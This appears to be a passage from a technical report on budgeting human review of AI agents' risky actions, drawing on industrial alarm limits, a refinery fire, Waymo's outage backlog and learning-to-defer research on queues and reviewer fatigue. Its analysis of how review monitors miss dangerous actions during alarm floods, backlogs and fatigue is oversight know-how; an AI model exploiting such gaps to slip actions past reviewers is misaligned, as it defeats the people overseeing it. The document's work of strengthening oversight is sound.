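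In refineries and chemical plants, the usual target is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) bases this on the roughly ten minutes an operator takes to assess the situation, act and see the process respond. The guide rates an average of about two alarms in ten minutes as sub-optimal and anything higher as poor. If each alarm took the operator's full attention for ten minutes, even the target rate would mean 100% utilization. The target is presumably workable because operators can do other things while they wait for a temperature or liquid level to change, whereas someone reading a script that an agent wants to run has no such wait.

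Plants have a separate limit for bursts. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, which by the IChemE Safety Centre's definition ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Ten alarms in ten minutes is roughly the most that people can respond to for a short time, so it would be a mistake to plan for that rate all day.

| Limit | What counts as one item | Time available for each | Equivalent in 12 hours |
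|---|---|---|---|
| Google's maximum | An incident, however many alerts it causes | 6 hours | 2 |
| Process-industry average | An alarm | 10 minutes | 72 |
| Start of an alarm flood | An alarm | 1 minute | 720 |

The process-industry average is 36 times Google's maximum, which is also the ratio of six hours per incident to ten minutes per alarm. So the limits differ because the work differs, though the people may have much the same capacity. Google counts investigation and repair as part of each incident, while a plant operator may only need to adjust a valve and watch the result. Designers should therefore redo the calculation for their own reviewers' work instead of copying either limit. Neither limit comes with a measured catch rate, so they are better evidence of what experienced organisations find workable than of how many true alarms people miss.

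The process-industry figures come from three largely consistent documents. The main American standard is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) published in 2009, updated in 2016 and had begun revising again by December 2022. The international standard is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682. It made only minor technical changes to the 2014 edition, which was based on ISA-18.2, so the limits are unlikely to have changed much. The third document is EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial plant owners and operators. The IChemE Safety Centre used the guide's 2013 edition, which allows up to 20 alarms in ten minutes during an upset, compared with ten in the ISA and IEC standards. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has since replaced that edition and is the source for EEMUA's current limits. It classes alarm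 systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded.

### When alarms arrive together

All these averages can look acceptable until a single event sets off many alarms at once. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes such a case in its 2024 report on a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. On 19 September 2022, one control console averaged 9.5 alarms an hour. The next day, after a series of process upsets, it received 3,712 in 12 hours. Shortly before the fire, an alarm warned that a drum was filling with liquid. It was one of 55 alarms in about seven minutes, and an operator radioed colleagues outside only after those seven minutes had passed. The console had marked the alarm as high priority, but a priority label does little good when the operator is overwhelmed.

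ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about 7.2 hours a month, so a plant could meet the target and still have a seven-hour flood during one operator's shift, as the CSB points out. The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, such as their length and peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA intends to do so. The refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and investigates whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

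A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a similar failure in a system much closer to an AI agent that asks for approval. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog and delayed responses that added to the congestion.

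Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company says the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

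City officials gave a less favourable account. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the emergency management director told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately and that one of the department's staff spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also said over 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

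Published figures aren't enough to work out how close Waymo's remote staff were to their limit beforehand. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 people on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, but those figures are from February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven self-driving companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

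Invented request rates can still show how quickly spare capacity disappears. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. That would keep 50 of 70 workers busy, a utilization of 71%. If a power cut then made 800 of those cars ask every ten minutes, the requests would require 117 workers. The queueing formula no longer applies above 100% utilization, because the queue keeps growing instead of settling at a stable average. In this case it would grow until so many cars were waiting that few were left to make new requests.

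Waymo's cars wait by default until someone answers, which made the backlog worse. Waiting is sensible when a single car requests help, but when many cars wait at once, they block junctions, and the congestion may have led other cars to request help too. A default that is safe for one case therefore needs a separate check for what happens when hundreds of cases trigger it together.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution early in its deployment and was now adjusting it to the size of its fleet. It has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can now mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director said cars in such a region would not need to ask remote staff about dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog,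 but it removes a human check when conditions are unusually difficult. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage. How often remote staff had told a car not to go would be a better test, but Waymo's statement does not include that figure.

At the company in the example, an expired password might similarly make 300 agents request unusual access within ten minutes. The two reviewers would need two and a half days to review those requests alone, and a dangerous action among them would wait more than a day on average. Before setting a budget, the designer should list the shared systems whose failure could make many agents defer at once, and estimate how many alarms each failure would cause. Extra staff on standby can handle some of these surges, but for the largest ones the trigger itself will have to adjust to the length of the queue.

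## Choosing which cases to defer when reviews are limited

The company in the example can carefully review about 120 actions a day, but its agents take 10,000. Choosing which ones to review is a problem of learning to defer, which means training a system to decide, case by case, whether to act on its own decision or defer to a person's. Doing this well requires estimating the reviewer's errors as well as the system's.

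### The rule when reviews are unlimited

For each case *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the expected cost of errors if the system decides alone, and *H*(*x*) the expected cost if a person decides. Both costs can include harmless actions wrongly refused as well as dangerous ones allowed. The aim is to minimise

sum of *H*(*x*) over deferred cases + sum of *S*(*x*) over the rest

Each case adds to only one of the two sums, so with unlimited reviews the best rule is to defer whenever *H*(*x*) is less than *S*(*x*).

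Choosing between doctors and an algorithm by their average error rates can give worse results than dividing the cases between them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%, but the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of cases and far more than its average on a small group of others. Leaving some cases to doctors cut the overall error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the time the algorithm saved to combine several doctors' judgements on those cases.

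Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that a model trained to handle every case can be a poor choice once people take some of them, because training effort goes into cases the model will never decide. Their method therefore trains the model mainly on the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against specialising because a specialised model is worst at the cases meant for people, so it will do badly if reviewers are off sick or overloaded and it has to decide those cases itself. For a trigger that guards against dangerous actions, this seems a good reason to train the system on every case, unless the safe default is to hold cases until someone reviews them.

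### The price of attention

With a limit of *B* reviews a day, the system must keep some cases that a person would decide better. Let *b*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) be the expected cost that a review would save, and let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

maximise the sum of *d*(*x*) × *b*(*x*), while keeping the sum of *d*(*x*) at or below *B*

A standard way to solve such problems is to replace the limit with a charge, λ, for each review used. This charge is called a Lagrange multiplier. The quantity to maximise becomes

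sum of *d*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) − λ × (sum of *d*(*x*) − *B*) = sum of *d*(*x*) × (*b*(*x*) − λ) + λ*B*

The final term is the same whichever cases the system defers, and each case contributes separately. So for any given λ, the best choice is to defer the cases where *b*(*x*) is greater than λ. If more than *B* cases qualify, the designer raises λ until exactly *B* do. No other *B* cases would then be a better choice, because any swap would replace a case where *b*(*x*) is above λ with one where it is not. If fewer than *B* cases would benefit from a review, λ is zero and some reviews go unused.

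This λ is the minimum expected benefit that justifies using one of the limited reviews on a case. It is also roughly the benefit of adding one more review a day. Okati and colleagues proved the rule for one model and one limit on human effort. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) extended it to any number of people and AI models, each with a fixed share of the work and its own λ. Each case should go to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting its λ.

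In the running example, every dangerous action is equally harmful and reviewers are equally good at spotting all of them. Ranking by expected saving is therefore the same as ranking by risk score, and the only question is where to put the threshold, *t*. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the alarms fill the budget when

9,980 × (1 − Φ(*t*)) + 20 × (1 − Φ(*t* − 2.5)) = 120

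The solution is the familiar threshold of about 2.3, at which 8 of the 20 dangerous actions never reach anyone.

To find the price of attention, the company needs the chance of danger in a case that only just reaches the threshold. At a score of 2.3, the bell curve for dangerous actions is 13.8 times as high as the one for harmless actions, but there are 499 harmless actions for each dangerous one. The odds of danger are therefore 13.8 to 499, a chance of about 2.7%. This is much lower than the average of 9.8% for all alarms, because most of the true alarms score well above the threshold. If a dangerous action costs $10,000 on average, reviewers catch 90%, and they never refuse a harmless action, the price of attention is

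0.9 × 0.027 × $10,000 ≈ $240

Raising the threshold to 2.4, to give reviewers some spare time, would raise the price to about $310.

A price this high suggests that the company has too few reviewers. If five minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5, another review would save nearly fifty times what it costs. Even at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a review at the current threshold would be worth about $37, so the case for hiring a few more people is much safer than the case for hiring many. By the same calculation, the company should keep hiring until the price falls to $5, which would mean a threshold of about 0.74, 2,300 alarms a day and 39 reviewers. But that assumes reviewers would still catch 90% of the dangerous actions, which is hard to believe given the evidence on rare targets, because fewer than 1% of those alarms would be true.

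### Why uncertainty is a poor guide on its own

Many triggers defer the cases where the system is least certain, or those least like its training data. Both approaches estimate something about *S*(*x*) but leave out *H*(*x*), so they can send people cases where a person does no better than the system. Ranking by uncertainty can also ignore how much harm a mistake would do. The following invented cases show how poor that ranking can be.

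| Action | Chance the system is wrong | Chance the reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a deliberately scrambled script | 45% | 45% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Email a file to an outside address | 20% | 5% | $1,000 | $150 |
| Delete an old backup | 2% | 0.5% | $50,000 | $750 |

Ranking the cases by expected saving puts the backup first and the script last, the reverse of ranking them by uncertainty. At a price of $240 per review, only the backup is worth reviewing. The script may still be too risky to run. If so, the remedy is to block it or test it in an isolated copy of the system, since a reviewer's guess would not help.

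Ranking cases by uncertainty is still better than not ranking them. Raghu and colleagues measured uncertainty as *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the algorithm's estimate of the chance of disease. This is largest when *m* is 50%. Deferring by this measure alone did better than leaving every case to the algorithm. Training separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors did better still. A designer with no records of reviewers' past decisions could reasonably start with uncertainty, weighted by how serious an error would be, and add a model of the reviewers later.

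In *ThriftyDAgger*, one robot called for help when its situation was novel or risky. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to a fleet of robots that shares a few supervisors. Each robot gets a priority score, and any free supervisor goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is idle. The most successful version put stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck.

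In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of supervision as the alternatives. The supervisors were trained programs, which don't get tired or inconsistent. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. The task was to push a block to a target, and several pushes were often equally good. People chose among them arbitrarily, which left the robot uncertain about which to copy even when any would have worked.

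### Separate limits for each reviewer

Reviewers have different skills and hours, which a rule with one overall limit on human review cannot take into account. Raghu and colleagues limited total human effort in their 2019 method, and Okati and colleagues limited the share of cases that go to people. Alves and colleagues, at the fraud detection company Feedzai, developed deferral under cost and capacity constraints (DeCCaF), which adds a workload limit for each person that can change from day to day without retraining.

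DeCCaF first trains an ordinary classifier to estimate the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model, the human expertise model, estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge a given case correctly. It learns from past cases and needs only one analyst's decision on each. Earlier methods generally required every analyst's decision on every training case, which few companies could arrange. The same model covers every analyst, with the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn what makes a case hard for everyone even when it has few decisions from any one person.

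A table called the capacity matrix lists the workload limits. Each row is a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and each column is an analyst. An entry of 40 means the analyst can take 40 cases in that batch, and a zero could mean a day off. A solver then searches for the assignment that gives each case to exactly one decision-maker, keeps everyone within their limit, and has the highest expected number of correct decisions.

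Assigning a batch of cases together can give better results than assigning them one at a time, because the best reviewer for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana would judge a database case correctly 95% of the time and a network case 90% of the time, while Ben would do so 90% and 50% of the time. Each has time for one case. If Ana gets the database case because she is better at it, Ben gets the network case, and their average accuracy is 72.5%. Swapping the cases raises it to 90%.

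DeCCaF multiplies each training case's weight by the cost of getting it wrong, so that costlier errors count for more. Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and DeCCaF assigned each one to the classifier or to one of nine synthetic fraud analysts, whose chance of error depended on the details of the application. The tests covered six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three ratios between the cost of missing a fraud and the cost of wrongly rejecting a customer. Each scenario had 25 variations.

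Alves and colleagues report an average 8.4% reduction in the cost of errors. DeCCaF clearly beat the main alternative, an earlier learning-to-defer method that sent each case to the best analyst with time left, in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, the comparison was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. That was one of the two scenarios where a missed fraud cost the most, about 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. In both, the human expertise model ranked analysts' chances of being right worse than chance. This failure is worrying because a trigger for dangerous actions also has to deal with misses that do far more harm than false alarms.

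The synthetic analysts also limit what a designer can conclude from the result. Their errors followed a fixed formula, whereas real people tire and may be inconsistent in ways that case records don't explain. In the test, the classifier handled only about a tenth of the alerts, while a company that can review 120 of 10,000 actions would leave nearly all of them to the system. DeCCaF distributed only alerts that the first model had raised, so it couldn't catch fraud that the first model missed.

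### What recent methods add

Most work since DeCCaF has tried to train deferral rules with fewer resources or to get more from each consultation. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) aims to learn how good each expert is from fewer expert answers. Its budget limits the questions put to experts during training, not the reviews once the system is running. For each training case, the method picks one expert at random and is more likely to ask them when the deferral rules still under consideration differ on how suitable that expert is. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, to correct for the questions it skipped.

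This matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. For the example company, having both reviewers label 1,000 past actions would take 2,000 reviews, or almost 17 days of the attention budget. A similar reduction would cut this to less than seven days. But the theoretical limit on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert is right about every case. That may be reasonable with a large and varied team, but a new type of attack could fool both of the company's reviewers.

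The benefit of a consultation also depends on what the system does with the answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth requesting, but they become useful if the system learns to subtract the error. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses too many network requests but rarely approves a bad one could still be valuable if a refusal led to a second opinion instead of a block. However, the method learns its corrections by seeing the true outcome every time, and a company often won't find out whether an action that a reviewer refused would have done harm.

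Other papers refine the penalty for deferring. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) sets a different penalty for each of eight experts in a test on pictures of clothing. At the highest penalties, deferral still lowered the combined total of errors and penalties, but only from 0.0844 to 0.0818, about 3%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to enforce workload limits and lets people's accuracy change with their workload.

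Wu, Kher and Smyth tested their rule on simulated streams of cases, in which the system had to learn who was good at what as it went along. In one test, a person and an image classifier shared the labelling of noisy pictures. Assigning cases by estimated skill led to fewer errors than random assignment at every division of work they tried. However, random assignment is a weak comparison, and the tests treated all errors as equally serious and gave the system the right answer immediately. They also found a modest benefit from collecting 100 cases and assigning them together, although very large batches did worse because the system learned too slowly. Waiting for a batch is practical when an agent can carry on with other work, but less so when someone is waiting for an answer.

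### Rare catastrophes

A deferral rule trained to minimise average error can score well and still miss the most dangerous actions. In the example, a system that never deferred would be right about 99.8% of all actions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that its training methods lead towards the best available balance of accuracy and cost, but even these guarantees are about averages. If training penalises catastrophes too lightly, a rule can achieve the best average and still let them through.

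The obvious remedy is to weight errors by severity. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 daily actions affect live customer systems. These include two of the 20 dangerous actions, and each of those two does 50 times as much harm as each of the other 18. The risk scores have the same distributions as before. If every deferred case must offer the same minimum saving, the threshold is now about 0.93 for actions on live systems and about 2.83 for all others.

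| | One threshold (2.3) | Two thresholds (0.93 and 2.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 119 | 119 |
| Less harmful dangerous actions shown (of 18) | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Most harmful dangerous actions shown (of 2) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Harm prevented at a 90% catch rate (of 118 units) | 62 | 91 |

The two thresholds prevent almost 50% more harm with the same number of reviews, even though reviewers see three fewer dangerous actions a day. A company that judged its trigger by the number of dangerous actions stopped would reject this improvement.

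The ratio of 50 doesn't have to be accurate, because these thresholds would still beat the single one if the worst actions were only six times as harmful as the others. The catch rate is a bigger concern. About 90 of the 119 alarms would now be about live systems, and only 2% of those would be true, so reviewers might become less alert to them. The change would still be worthwhile if reviewers caught at least 60% of the dangerous actions on live systems, assuming the catch rate for the others stayed at 90%.

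Severity weights cannot help with dangers that are missing from the training data, because there are no examples to weight. If the data contain only two or three examples of a danger, a large weight may teach the system the accidental details of those cases. It is therefore safer to base severity on features the designer can identify in advance, such as access to live systems or irreversible actions, than on the few disasters that have already happened.

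### Unfamiliar cases

Severity weights also depend on a reasonable estimate of the chance of danger, which is hardest to make for an action unlike anything seen before. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, using about 100,000 eye photographs, roughly 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared two methods that learn when to defer with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty is high. A good method should defer the images the system would get wrong, raising its accuracy on the rest.

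The learned methods had trouble even with familiar images. Both helped at first, but one began to do worse once it deferred more than about 15% of images, and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On images with added visual noise, this method consistently deferred ones it would have got right. Some uncertainty methods did much better, particularly SWAG, which estimates how much predictions vary across plausible versions of the same model. But MC Dropout, another popular uncertainty method, made accuracy worse as it deferred more, even on familiar images.

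This is a good reason to test any deferral rule on deliberately altered cases before relying on it. It is weaker evidence against learning to defer in general, because the study covered only two such methods and one dataset, and didn't measure whether a doctor would have done better than the system on the deferred images. Better measures of uncertainty may not be enough either. On photographs from a different camera, none of the models classified well enough for Wundram and Baumgartner to compare deferral usefully.

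Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that learns only from reviewed cases gets no feedback on the ones it accepts. If its trigger underestimates the danger of an unfamiliar action, the system may therefore never collect the evidence to correct that estimate. They propose assuming the lowest reliability consistent with the evidence so far, so that the system defers more when it has little evidence.

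This caution can be very expensive when dangers are rare. If reviewers have checked 3,000 actions of a new type and found nothing wrong, the rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If one dangerous action would cost $1 million, each further review could be worth up to $900, well above the $240 price. It would take about 11,000 clean reviews, or more than 90 days of the company's entire budget, to bring the highest plausible value of a further review below that price. Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right. Real reviewers will miss some dangerous actions, and each miss will go into the records as evidence that the action was safe.

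Setting aside a fixed number of reviews for unfamiliar cases limits this drawback. If the company reserved 20 of its 120 daily reviews, it would have to raise the main threshold to about 2.37, and reviewers would stop about 0.5 fewer dangerous actions a day. The reserved reviews would make up for this directly only if about 3% of the reserved cases were dangerous, roughly 15 times the rate for all actions. Many kinds of novelty won't reach that rate, since agents do new but harmless things whenever someone starts a new project. The stronger reason for reserving reviews is to find out where the scores are wrong, and that benefit is hard to estimate in advance. A small reserve therefore seems sensible, with more reviews for unfamiliar actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

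Reviewers may find these cases difficult too, and a human expertise model has little basis for predicting how well they will do. The company could use the 20 reserved reviews to have two people independently examine the same ten cases. Their disagreements would help identify actions that need a specialist, or that the system should block until someone understands them.

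## Adjusting the trigger to backlog and fatigue

In the running example, the trigger defers a case only if the expected saving from a review is at least about $240, whatever the time of day. But a review costs the company less when the queue is empty than when thirty cases are waiting and the reviewers have been working since morning. A trigger can account for this by deferring less as the queue grows or the reviewers tire. This protects the catch rate, but it also suppresses more alarms when reviewers are busiest.

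### Why more deferral can stop less danger

Lowering the example company's threshold from 2.3 to 1.5 raises alarms from 119 to 684 a day. This helps only if reviewers still catch more than 62% of the dangerous actions flagged to them. If their catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, they would stop 8.4 dangerous actions a day instead of 10.4, because they would catch about 2.6 of the newly flagged ones but miss 4.6 that they would have caught before.

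This doesn't make 119 the right number of alarms. The best threshold depends on how quickly the catch rate falls in between, which nobody has measured. It might fall in a straight line from 90% at 119 alarms to 50% at 684. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a different curve in their model of people who check AI output. They assume that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking for it. Suppose the company's reviewers split the same working hours evenly among *n* alarms, and no error is impossible to find. If they catch 90% at 119 alarms, their catch rate is then

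1 − 0.1^(119 ÷ *n*)

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Dangerous actions shown | Stopped, straight-line fall | Stopped, time split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 119 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2.0 | 241 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 684 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 5.5 |

If the catch rate falls in a straight line as workload rises, the company should lower its threshold to about 2.0, even though its reviewers would get twice as many alarms as they can examine carefully. If the catch rate falls exponentially, the threshold should stay at 2.3. A threshold of 1.5 is too low in both cases. Measuring catch rates at several workloads would show which curve fits better, but any fixed threshold will be wrong some of the time because the backlog and the reviewers' fatigue change during the day.

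### Deferring less as the queue grows

Saketos and colleagues studied a language model that answers questions and can defer any of them to a queue of human experts. Time passes in rounds, with at most one new question in each. A wrong answer has a cost and so does a review, and every waiting question adds a holding cost in each round. The best rule is to defer when

chance of an error × cost of an error > marginal cost of deferral

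The marginal cost of deferring a case is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from having one more case in the queue, so it changes with the backlog. An exact calculation has to work backwards from the final round, because deferring a case now affects which later cases are worth deferring.

Ignoring future arrivals makes the calculation much simpler. Let the service rate be the chance that the experts finish a case in a given round, so that a rate of 0.5 means two rounds per case on average. A new case that joins *b* others has to wait for *b* + 1 reviews, so

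marginal cost = review cost + holding cost × (*b* + 1) ÷ service rate

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review as 2 and each round of waiting as 0.5, and the service rate is 0.5. Deferring one more case then adds a loss of 3 + *b*, where *b* is the number of cases already waiting. With an empty queue, the system should defer any answer that has more than a 3% chance of being wrong. With 17 cases waiting, the threshold rises to 20%. With 97 waiting, it reaches 100%, so the system would not defer even an answer that was certain to be wrong. The full rule also counts the delay to cases that arrive later, which raises the threshold further.

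Saketos and colleagues tested the full rule on questions from school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exams. Small language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was the confidence score. They measured performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who already knew how often the model was right at each confidence level. One version of their method had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Methods that ignored the queue had at least 24 times as much regret in eight of the nine.

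This advantage came entirely from congestion and disappeared when experts finished every case immediately. When they finished a case in only 20% of rounds, the methods that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time. The experts in these tests were simulated, and the penalty for an error was only four times the penalty for a review. In the running example, the penalty for a dangerous action is 2,000 times that for using five minutes of a reviewer's time, so it would take a far longer queue to justify letting one through.

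The rule keeps queues short by accepting more errors. In another simulation, the average queue stayed below one case however slow the experts were, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 99% with immediate reviews to 77% with the slowest experts. The model alone would have got 68% right. At a service rate of 0.5, raising the holding cost a hundredfold cut the share of questions deferred from 50% to 23%, and accuracy from 91% to 81%. A company that raises the holding cost because users complain about delays therefore also accepts more danger.

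In ordinary traffic, the example company would gain only a little from such a rule. Suppose its threshold is 2.0 when a reviewer is free and 2.5 when both are busy. Under the earlier queueing model, the reviewers would see 10.8 dangerous actions a day, the same as with a fixed threshold of 2.4. The average time to a decision would fall from about 12 minutes to 8, but the reviewers would have 106 alarms a day instead of 93, with less time to recover between them. The rule would help more during a surge, such as the 300 requests from an expired password, because it would stop adding low-risk cases to a queue already days long.

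### Separate counts for different kinds of case

Counting the whole queue treats every waiting case alike. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, use separate counts for different types of social media post. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. In their model, the system immediately keeps or removes each post and may also send it to a person, who can reverse the decision. It sends a post for review when

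β × expected harm from a wrong decision per period × lifetime of the post ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting

The harm can come from leaving up a bad post or taking down a good one, and the lifetime is how long people would keep viewing the post. The constant β sets the balance between reviewing more posts and reviewing them sooner. Whenever a reviewer is free, they take the next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review each type.

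The number of waiting posts replaces the Lagrange multiplier λ from the rule for a fixed number of reviews. When too many posts of one type arrive, their queue grows and the system sends fewer of them for review. The designer doesn't have to forecast arrivals or staffing, because the queue reflects both.

In one simulation, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, enough to review about 75% and 17% of new posts. The rule did nearly as well as an idealised benchmark in which reviews caused no delay. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to known staffing levels. In a simpler example, reviewers could handle only half of the posts, and sending them everything also failed. The queue grew until people had stopped viewing most posts before anyone reviewed them.

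The rule makes sense for posts because a late review can still prevent some of the harm. If an agent has already deleted a database or sent a file to a stranger, a late review may achieve nothing. For actions like these, the system has to wait for the review before acting, so a backlog mainly delays work.

### Learning only from reviewed cases

An early mistake can become permanent when a system learns only from reviewed cases. Saketos and colleagues observed this with a version of their method that used simple averages. In one setting, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, depending largely on whether it had stopped deferring too soon.

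Their main method avoids this with the cautious estimate described earlier. For a class of cases where all *N* reviews found the system right, this lower bound on its accuracy is

e^(−*c* ÷ *N*)

where *c* is about 14 for a run of 100,000 rounds. The bound is only 25% after ten correct answers out of ten, 87% after 100 and 98.6% after 1,000. A class that nobody has reviewed starts at zero, so the system assumes that every answer in it is wrong.

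A backlog weakens this protection. Under the simplified rule with the costs above, a system with an empty queue would need 459 reviews without an error before it stopped deferring a class of cases. With 17 cases waiting, it would need only 63. At a company that is always busy, the system would therefore stop deferring on much less evidence. That evidence would also come mostly from quieter periods, which could be misleading if dangerous actions were more common at busy times.

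Cautious estimates may not help if the cases never reach the front of the queue. Lykouris and Weng show this with a simulated platform that receives text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The system knows nothing about videos at first, so it assumes that reviewing them could be very valuable. But text posts stay up ten times as long. With the simulation's settings, new text posts can join the queue until at least 36 are waiting, but videos only until eight are. Reviewers always take the longer queue first, so they saw none of the about 38,000 videos that arrived during the simulation. With no evidence that videos were harmful, the system left them all up.

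Lykouris and Weng's solution is a separate queue that holds only one post, which reviewers always take first. A post can enter it only if the system still can't tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average. In the simulation, this queue was enough for the system to learn early that most videos were harmful, and holding only one post limited how much reviewing time the queue used. The 20 daily reviews that the example company might reserve for unfamiliar actions could serve the same purpose, but only if the trigger ignored the backlog when choosing them.

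Both papers assume perfect reviewers, but a problem that a tired reviewer misses would be recorded as evidence of safety. Decisions made during a long backlog should therefore count for less as evidence, or a second person should check a sample of them before the system learns from them.

### Deferring less as reviewers tire

A queue can be short while the person at the end of it is exhausted. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents a method called FALCON, which takes into account how many cases a person has already reviewed in a session. It assumes that people get better during a short warm-up and then decline. If *n* is the number of cases reviewed so far and *n*₁ is the number at which accuracy peaks, accuracy during the warm-up is

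start + (peak − start) × (*n* ÷ *n*₁)²

and afterwards it is

floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* is its steepness. One of the paper's example curves has a peak of 95%, a floor of 50% and a *k* of 0.09. If the midpoint comes at 100 cases, accuracy is about 94% after 60 cases, just over 72% after 100 and 51% after 140. A trigger based on constant accuracy would be badly wrong for the later cases.

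FALCON bases each decision on the case itself and the person's workload so far. The workload rises by one whenever the person takes a case and stays the same when the AI takes it. Deferring a moderately hard case in the morning can therefore make the person less accurate on a harder one later. The system learns from simulated sessions when deferring a case is worth the extra fatigue.

The designer also sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases that people handle, such as 55% and 65%. If the system defers too much or too little during training, a Lagrange multiplier rises and increases the penalty. These limits apply to the average session, so a person could still get far too many cases in any one session. For a trigger that guards against rare dangers, the lower limit could also keep reviewers in practice.

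The paper tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Averaged over every possible split of the work between the person and the AI, FALCON's accuracy was between 0.9 and 3 percentage points higher than the best alternative's on all four sets. On the everyday objects, its lead was 0.8 points when people's accuracy stayed high, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5 points with rapid fatigue, with each method trained on the pattern it was tested on. The lead grew with fatigue, as expected if the gain came from allowing for it.

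However, the tests used only simulated experts, programmed to give random wrong answers more often as their workload rose. FALCON received the exact workload figure that determined their accuracy. Every case added the same amount of fatigue, and the experts didn't recover until the next session. The section called "Real-world Human Studies" also used simulated experts, but with a published fatigue curve for radiologists, whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This makes the size of the decline more realistic, but it doesn't show that FALCON would work with radiologists.

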